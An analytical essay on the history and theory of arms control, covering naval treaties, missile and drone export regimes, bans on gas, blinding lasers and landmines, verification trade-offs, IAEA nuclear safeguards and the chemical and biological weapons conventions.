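Extending the limits was harder than agreeing on the first ones. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the importance of each power's maritime interests and could not apply to other types of ship. France and Italy stayed away from a 1927 conference in Geneva on smaller warships, and the other three powers failed to agree there. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the halt on new battleships to 1936 and limited cruiser tonnage. According to EBSCO's *London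 Naval Treaty*, Japan was allowed 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light ones, again less than Britain or the United States.

Many Japanese officers resented this inferior status, and a "Fleet Faction" within the navy campaigned for parity. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Notice from any one power ended the treaty for all five, so it expired on 31 December 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker successor in March 1936 without Japan or Italy. Its escalator clauses let members exceed the limits if a non-member did so (Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, 2019).

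The Washington treaty is graded "temporary". It changed behaviour most clearly in 1922, when the powers abandoned ships under construction, although Congress might have cancelled some of the American ones anyway. Its later effect on the United States is less certain, because even in 1936 the country did not plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London, blamed Congress, the president and public opinion for this, not the treaties. Naval Gazing acknowledges extensive cheating but considers it unfair to call the treaties ineffective.

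In Barrett's model, a rule that frees every member once one leaves would have kept Japan in the treaty, because all members lose when it collapses. But the model assumes that countries are identical and that their costs and benefits never change. By 1934 Japan's leaders no longer thought the limits served them, and with so few members, a single departure was enough to end the system. A small group makes agreement easier, but it can also make each member's participation essential.

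### Missiles and drones

The naval powers were the same five countries throughout, whereas the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) had to deal with a growing number of suppliers. Canada, France, Italy, Japan, Britain, the United States and West Germany created it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The regime is a set of export guidelines, not a treaty, and now has 35 members. Under its strictest guidelines, members should normally refuse to export missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

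The regime had some early success with ballistic missiles, which are difficult to develop without foreign help. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under American pressure. But North Korea, which is not a member, sold missiles or missile technology to Iran, Syria and Pakistan.

Drones were harder to control because more countries could make them, often with commercial engines, electronics and satellite navigation. The United States sold its large armed drones to only a few close allies. China, which is outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold armed drones to countries including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq. Turkey is a member, but its widely exported Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, well below the payload threshold for the regime's strictest controls. Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that Russia has used heavily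 in Ukraine, carries even less. In 2020 the American government loosened its interpretation of the regime's guidelines for slower drones, partly because it was losing sales to competitors.

Much of this trade broke no rule. The founders had set the payload limit with nuclear warheads in mind, and small drones with conventional explosives fell below it, much as cruisers had fallen outside the tonnage ratios. The new suppliers did make restraint less attractive to the old ones, because a buyer they refused could now go elsewhere. The regime may still slow the spread of larger missiles, so the growth of the drone trade is not evidence that the regime failed altogether.

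### Is a small number of actors a cause of success?

The naval case suggests that governments reach agreement more easily when few are involved. Hughes could set out specific cuts for the three largest navies in a single speech, and only five governments had to accept the result. He probably could not have done the same with forty countries that could each build battleships.

The evidence that having few actors makes a regime last is weaker. The 1922 naval treaty ended in 1936, even though the number of naval powers had not changed. Most of the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which needed only two parties, have also ended.

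Technologies with few actors are often expensive and difficult to build, which helps a regime in other ways too. Battleships needed large shipyards, which kept new countries out and made cheating easier to see. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the Washington treaty may have had no verification clause because the powers could observe each other's construction. Drone costs fell as the number of suppliers grew, so we can't tell from that case how much each change contributed to the regime's erosion.

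According to notes on his work at adambrown.info, the political theorist Russell Hardin similarly argued that Olson had confused the size of a group with whether any member gains enough to provide the common benefit alone. Small groups often contain such a member, but large ones can too. Nearly every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, for example, yet Barrett argues that the benefits of banning ozone-depleting chemicals were so large that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other did.

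The number of key actors therefore predicts whether states can reach an agreement better than it predicts how long the agreement will last. How long it lasts depends more on whether it stays expensive for new actors to enter the field and whether each key actor still prefers the agreement to acting alone.

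## Will states give up weapons that are useful in war?

Whether a state prefers an agreement on a weapon to acting alone depends largely on how much the weapon would help it in a war. Some scholars conclude that states ban only weapons that don't work, which Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, accepts is often but not always true. Crootof quotes a 1928 study of aerial bombardment, according to which the Hague conferences had kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes but condemned inefficient bullets and "perfectly useless free balloons". In the Second World War, however, Britain and Germany did not use poison gas on the battlefield, although it had some military value, but they bombed each other's cities, which achieved far less than air planners had promised.

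### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth explain such cases by distinguishing desirability from feasibility. States may want a restriction but be unable to keep it. They weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, which may come from cruel injuries, harm to civilians, or a threat to stability or the social order.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, asked which traits make a weapon easier or harder to regulate. Crootof considered only bans, and called a ban successful if states had enacted it and limited their use of the weapon. The table compares Watts's and Crootof's criteria with those of Scharre and Lamberth, who drew on both.

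| Scharre and Lamberth | Watts | Crootof |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness | Ineffectiveness; other means to the same end |
| Perceived horror | Whether army medics can treat the wounds; disruptiveness; notoriety | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects; public concern |
| Clarity | – | Clear and narrow prohibition |
| Ability to comply | – | – |
| Verification | – | – |
| Number of states needed | – | Sufficient state commitment |
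| Earlier rules on similar weapons | – | Prior regulation |
| No separate factor | Novelty; how widely armies have deployed the weapon | – |

Watts considers effectiveness the most important criterion and distinguishes weapons that reach targets others can't from weapons that can win a battle or even a war. Incendiary weapons belong to the first group because they can reach troops in bunkers and trenches. Despite long campaigns against them, states have agreed only to restrict their use near civilians. Scharre and Lamberth write that Crootof also puts effectiveness first, but she does not rank her criteria. She calls state commitment the best indicator of success, which is nearly circular, because a committed state is one willing to keep the ban.

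It is also hard to explain bans by how horrible a weapon is. Scharre and Lamberth concede that it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed, or why police may fire expanding bullets but armies may not. A weapon's horror can't explain why states banned it if the ban is the only evidence that the weapon is especially horrible.

Military utility is easier to judge independently, but it changes with the threats a state faces. From 1607, Japan's Tokugawa government took control of the country's gunsmiths and ordered so few guns that firearms almost ceased to matter for about 250 years. Japan had no strong foreign enemy and hardly any internal wars then. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the wealthy in 1523, but when he went to war with France in 1543, he allowed every male aged 16 or over to have a gun.

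### The record of 44 attempts

An appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's study lists 44 attempts at restraint, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and gives a verdict on each. The totals below are based on those verdicts, with each row counted once. A row counts as fully successful only if its verdict mentions no military exceptions, mixed results or current threat to the restraint.

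| Verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful | 15 |
| Successful with exceptions, mixed or under threat | 14 |
| Short-lived or collapsed | 6 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 29 worked at least in part. That share probably overstates how often states give up something they want. Four of the 15 full successes kept weapons out of Antarctica, outer space, the moon and the seabed, where they had little military value. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, those agreements were shallow. The attempts also overlap, since four of them concern chemical weapons.

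The same appendix can be used to compare total bans with partial rules. It labels 17 rows with known outcomes as bans on use, with or without a ban on production. One of these, the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities, belongs with the partial rules because it still allowed air forces to bomb defended cities. The other partial rules governed submarines, landmines and incendiary weapons.

| Type of rule | Successful | Qualified success | Short-lived | Failed |
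|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use (16) | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Rule allowing some uses (4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Scharre and Lamberth attribute this difference largely to clarity, since a total ban leaves less to argue about. But another reason may be that states accept total bans mainly on weapons they can do without. Governments rejected a ban on submarines in 1899 and again in 1921–22, so a partial rule was the most they would accept. Landmines are a better test because states tried both approaches. Rules agreed in 1980 required armies to keep mines away from civilians or mark the minefields, but many armies ignored these rules. The total ban of 1997 worked better, although it bound only the states that chose to join.

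### Submarines and bombers

The rules for submarines came from older law written for surface ships. A warship could stop a merchant ship, search it and sometimes sink it, but had to get the crew to safety first. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage, concealment, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

In the first months of the First World War, German submarines mostly followed these rules anyway. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and it told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany declared a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, American protests led Germany to show some restraint again. In January 1917 it declared unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to break the stalemate.

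The interwar treaties repeated the old rules without solving the problem. On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rules. British merchant ships again carried guns and could now report a submarine's position by radio, and within weeks Germany permitted some attacks without warning. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The grade for the interwar submarine rules is "failed" rather than "temporary", because German submarines had shown at least as much restraint in 1914, before the interwar treaties existed, as they briefly did in 1939.

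Restraint in bombing lasted longer. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the 1907 rule protected only undefended cities. Poland could barely strike back, but Britain could, and Hitler reserved to himself any decision to launch "terror attacks" on it. Britain and Germany at first aimed at military targets when bombing each other, but their bombers were too inaccurate to hit only those.

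On 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and each side believed it was only retaliating. Scharre and Lamberth therefore blame accident and an unclear rule more than the usefulness of bombing cities. Watts gives more weight to usefulness, noting that states repeatedly rejected limits on aircraft and submarines themselves because these could reach targets that nothing else could. The two explanations are compatible, because governments valued aircraft too highly to ban them and so could only restrict their use, with a rule that a navigation error could break.

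### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers required armies to give up much less. The 1995 protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It excludes blinding as a side effect of a lawful use, such as disabling an enemy's optical equipment. Armies could also keep dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. American troops used them at checkpoints in Iraq in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings.

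When states agreed to the protocol banning blinding lasers, no army had deployed one, so none had to give one up. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development, but these seem to have been intended mainly to defeat optical sensors. In Lawfare in 2015, Crootof called the protocol by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, because no signatory had violated it and no state had used such lasers in armed conflict. By July 2024 the protocol had 110 parties, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law.

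The protocol's grade is "durable", but there is less evidence that it changed behaviour than its perfect record suggests, because armies wanted lasers mainly for other purposes. Crootof considers the protocol a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves and can do some things no other weapon can.

### Poison gas

Poison gas is a harder case because armies had used it on a huge scale. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned gas only when it came from projectiles. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. Germany argued that it had complied with the declaration, but soon both sides were firing gas shells. Armies adapted with masks and other protective gear. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's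 dead.

In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but made no significant use of it in combat. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to fear of reprisal and to low military utility, as governments knew by then that gas would probably not decide a battle. Japan did use gas against China, which had none. Scharre and Lamberth also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

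Scholars disagree about how useful gas is. Watts argues that it never offered enough advantage to count as effective, and that it can blow back on the troops who release it. Crootof argues that it has proved useful in many situations, and treats its ban as an exception to the rule that states keep effective weapons. Scharre and Lamberth are closer to Crootof. They point out that even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which makes it harder to breathe, see and shoot accurately.

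In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that utility and fear are not enough to explain the restraint. In his account, governments came to see gas as a weapon that civilised states do not use, so using it needed more justification than using other weapons. Watts quotes his observation that the 1899 declaration prohibited gas shells altogether, against soldiers as well as civilians. It did so before armies had any real experience of them. Price traced this attitude partly to much older prohibitions on poison. One difficulty for his account is that the United States refused to support the declaration because the effects of gas were still unknown.

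The two explanations differ most when the victims can neither retaliate nor protect themselves. In that situation, fear of reprisal doesn't deter the use of gas, but a taboo still should. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's forces used gas mainly on people without masks, both before and after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 2013, which fits the first explanation better. The taboo did have some effect, because Syria joined only after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. Assad's government always denied using gas.

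The US State Department concluded in May 2024 that Russian forces had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in Ukraine. Russia denied the accusation. The CWC allows police to use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. Utility and the absence of reprisal again explain the reported use, since gas can drive soldiers out of trenches and Ukraine has no chemical weapons to retaliate with. They explain less well why the reports did not involve nerve agents, which are far deadlier. A taboo might explain that, but so might the risk of a Western response.

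How useful gas is and the fear of reprisal explain fairly well who is attacked with it, while the taboo helps explain why its use is rare and why governments that use it deny it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is graded "partial" because its members have destroyed their declared stockpiles, but Syria's repeated use of gas after joining is a serious exception.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but no state that built them has given them up because a treaty required it. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet warheads under agreements in the 1990s, but they had inherited them, and Moscow controlled their launch.

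The nuclear powers have accepted limits on numbers, testing and where they place the weapons, but not a ban. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but it could not decide whether it always would. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty prohibiting the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that these states have continued to resist disarmament and have increased spending on their arsenals.

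Fear of reprisal helps explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but it also gives governments a reason to keep them, because a state that disarms can no longer threaten nuclear retaliation. Both sides kept stocks of gas during the Second World War for the same reason. They could give those stocks up later because other weapons, including nuclear ones, could deter an attack instead, but nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute.

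### The Mine Ban Treaty

Antipersonnel mines fall between blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in military usefulness. They are cheap and useful for defending a border, but armies have other ways to do the job. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, according to Scharre and Lamberth. Campaigners first sought a ban through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which required every member to agree, and only 14 governments supported them at its 1995 conference. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately, and 122 signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997.

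By 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines since it was signed. The treaty also influenced some states that did not join. The United States, which had wanted exceptions that other governments refused, pledged in 2014 not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. But the United States, Russia and China have still not joined, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that after the Cold War many members felt they were giving up weapons they no longer used.

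Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested that suspicion. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland announced similar plans in April. After the required six months' notice, the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

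Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Ukraine, instead of withdrawing, claims to have "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow. Formal withdrawal would not have helped, because the treaty does not let a state at war complete its exit until the fighting ends. The five departures leave the treaty with roughly 160 members.

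Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines. The withdrawals from the mine ban treaty can't have contributed much, since the first took effect four days before the end of the year. Explosives left from earlier conflicts also cause many casualties. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that at least 58 states and territories still have mines in the ground.

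The Mine Ban Treaty is graded "partial". Its members destroyed millions of mines and most still keep the ban, but the largest military powers never joined. Five members left when they came to see mines as useful again, even though the treaty had stigmatised mines for almost thirty years. Bordering Russia doesn't fully explain why they left, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed.

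## Can forbidden uses be told apart from permitted ones, and can compliance be checked?

A state that gives up a useful weapon takes a risk if a rival secretly keeps its own, so it will want a way to check that the rival has complied. How hard this is depends largely on what else the technology does. A battleship is recognizable on sight as a warship. A uranium enrichment plant may be making reactor fuel or bomb material, and the two look the same from outside. When permitted and forbidden uses are harder to tell apart, inspectors need to see more, and the inspected state has to reveal more.

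### What makes a technology hard to check

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so the label "dual-use" can't explain why states control some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) proposes two measures instead. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It is low when military and civilian versions look alike, come from the same production lines, operate in the same places or can be converted quickly from one to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

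When distinguishability is low, inspectors must look more closely, and if integration is also high, each inspection reveals more that the inspected state wants to keep secret. To check a limit on armed drones, for example, inspectors might have to visit factories that make commercial ones. They could learn trade secrets there, or find out which factories to bomb in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 weapons technologies. Five of them changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. The table shows how many led to an agreement.

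| Military and civilian versions | Integration | Episodes | With an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | 16 | Warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons |

States reached agreements in all 18 episodes where the two versions were easy to tell apart, but in only 4 of the 11 where they were not. Among the easy cases, integration affected how states checked each other, not whether they agreed. For aircraft and tanks, which armies use everywhere, states relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) also notes that AI differs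 from nuclear technology in being digital and hard to detect.

These totals probably make the theory look stronger than it is. Vaynman and Volpe themselves scored the technologies, and they counted agreements whether or not they changed anyone's behaviour. Victors imposed three of the 18 agreements on defeated countries. Motor vehicles were counted as strong support for the theory, although the summary of results mentions no attempt to limit them.

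Cases where the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same are better evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in 1972. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the agreement to better spy satellites. This is compatible with an explanation based on the separation of missiles from space rockets, since satellites help only if there is a difference to photograph. But the 1972 limits also required little restraint from either side, which made them easier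 to accept.

Satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart from weapons. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for satellite inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

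Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Bad relations can't fully explain this, because the two governments signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979.

### When no level of monitoring works

Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse weapons inspections because inspectors also learn things that a rival could use in a war. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why states so rarely limit their weapons, but Coe and Vaynman consider it incomplete because a state could remove the doubt by letting inspectors in.

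In the model, one state is tempted to arm and another monitors it. The monitoring state offers a reward for restraint and withdraws it if it detects cheating. It also withdraws the reward if the attempt to arm succeeds, because the newly armed state then reveals its weapon to use it in bargaining.

A deal needs better monitoring when successful arming is worth more, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, that success is worth 50, and that the reward for complying is worth 10. Ignoring the discount on future gains, cheating brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. If t is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, the expected loss from cheating is (0.1 + 0.9t) × 10. The loss equals the gain when t is one third, so monitoring must detect at least a third of such attempts. If success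 were worth 100, the expected gain would be 9, and t would have to be about 0.89.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. If the limit in this example is t = 0.5, any level of monitoring between one third and one half will work. If it is t = 0.2, no level satisfies both sides, and the deal fails even though both states would prefer it to an arms race.

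Inspections expose more of a state's other secrets when those secrets are kept close to what is being inspected. Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq between 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct United Nations (UN) inspectors. The office that had concealed those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

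Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support their account of why he resisted inspections. Their claim about the war is less certain, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and full inspections might not have changed that policy.

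States may oppose inspections to hide weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have shown France how few forces Britain had to honour its promise of help against Germany.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most secret plants. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed continuous monitoring at only one missile plant in each country. A sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

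The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about the danger. It came to believe that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. So the severity of the trade-off depends partly on who judges it. According to New Books Network (2026), Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that the uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible.

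### How nuclear safeguards work

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful use under an international agency. That agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957. American officials already knew how closely the peaceful and military uses overlapped. Vaynman and Volpe quote one who warned in 1955 that many countries would be able to produce large amounts of material that served either purpose.

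The overlap between civilian and military nuclear technology begins with enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier isotope gathers near the wall. A plant links thousands of centrifuges, each enriching the gas a little more. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. An operator can get from the reactor level to the weapons level by feeding the enriched gas through the same machines again.

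| Share of uranium-235 | Other uranium left per kilogram of uranium-235 | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 142 kg | Natural uranium |
| 5% | 19 kg | Fuel for power reactors |
| 20% | 4 kg | Where the IAEA's category of high-enriched uranium begins |
| 90% | 0.1 kg | Typical of weapons |

At 5 per cent enrichment, the plant has already removed 123 of the original 142 kilograms of unwanted uranium. This is only a rough guide to the work involved, but it shows why a country with a stock of reactor fuel has much less enrichment left to do to make bomb material. Reactors provide another route by turning some of their uranium-238 into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel.

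Critics therefore say that Atoms for Peace spread the means to make nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Defenders of the policy reply that the knowledge was spreading anyway and that help gave suppliers a way to insist on inspections. Countries that already wanted a bomb may also have sought more help, which would make the effect of that help look larger than it was. India's reactor came with a promise of peaceful use but no international inspections, so the Indian case is stronger evidence against sharing without safeguards than against all sharing.

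Vaynman and Volpe argue that so many countries later accepted inspections because nuclear technology has a limited role. A nuclear plant is usually separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who visit it learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They raised no risk to their conventional forces, and they saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that they had no secret bomb programme.

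Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records against what they count and measure. They also use seals and cameras to detect movement of material between visits. They aim to notice the loss of one "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. How quickly they need to notice depends on how long a state would take to turn the material into metal weapon parts, assuming everything else was ready.

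| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| High-enriched uranium oxide | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The US Department of Energy sets its plutonium threshold at 4 kilograms, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about who might be building a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often. Its members would have to pay for the extra inspections, so the choice of threshold is partly political.

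Inspectors can miss a violation on one visit and still catch it on a later one. If each round of inspections has a chance p of detecting the violation, and the rounds are independent, the chance of detecting it at least once in n rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a country has 40 plants, and one is being used for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors choose 10 at random in each yearly round, and a visit to that plant has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the violation. Then p is 10/40 × 0.5, or 0.125. If they visit 20 plants a year, p is 0.25.

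| Years of cheating | Chance of detection, 10 visits a year | Chance of detection, 20 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 49% | 76% |
| 10 | 74% | 94% |
| 20 | 93% | 99.7% |

Even light inspection is therefore a serious threat to a programme that needs ten years, but little threat to a state that can divert plutonium metal and shape it into weapon parts within ten days. Inspectors must check such material much more often. The calculation also assumes that the same trick doesn't fool inspectors every time and that the plant where the violation occurs is on their list. If it isn't, p is zero and more visits won't help detect the violation.

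Iraq exploited this weakness before 1991. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. Most of its weapons programme was at undeclared sites that they did not inspect. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. American intelligence had also missed how far this effort had progressed. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had come very close to acquiring nuclear weapons.

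The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including undeclared ones. This access matters because a country can get centrifuges secretly, as Libya did from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network.

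But the Additional Protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 182 countries had comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, and 137 of these also had the protocol in force. The IAEA concluded for only 75 of the 137 that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, a finding that also covers undeclared material. Inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities that year, but they could not give the same assurance about the other countries, which were not necessarily hiding anything.

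Access can also end suddenly. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them since, Murphy reports (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. At 60 per cent, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency can no longer establish the stock's size or location, EconoTimes reports (*IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

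In the dispute over IAEA access to its sites, Iran has cited its security and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, as the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

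Coe and Vaynman's trade-off fits the dispute well. A government that expects more air strikes has a reason to hide its sites whether or not it is building a bomb, so outsiders can't tell from the secrecy whether it is building one. Coe and Vaynman had used the same trade-off to explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of civilian plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

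### Chemical and biological weapons compared

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) both ban by purpose. Under the CWC, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for something the treaty allows, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and keeps only a suitable type and amount. A waterworks may store chlorine, but an army may not put it in a bomb. The purpose test means that a state can't escape the ban by inventing a new poison. But inspectors can't see a purpose, so the CWC also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

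- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin and mustard gas. A member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use. One is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes and which is one step away from mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that now goes into plastics. Members must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of one of these chemicals in a year.

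Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared plants and compare their records and equipment with the declarations. The chemical industry helped shape these rules, partly to protect its trade secrets. A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, but no member is known to have done so.

The BWC applies a similar purpose test to microbes and toxins but has no inspectors. Its members have agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many do not submit them. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries can veto any action. Talks on adding inspections broke down in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

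| | CWC | BWC |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members | 193 | Nearly 190 |
| Permanent staff | About 500 | About 4 |
| Routine inspections of industry | About 240 a year before the Covid-19 pandemic | None |
| Weapons destroyed under inspection | About 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents | None |

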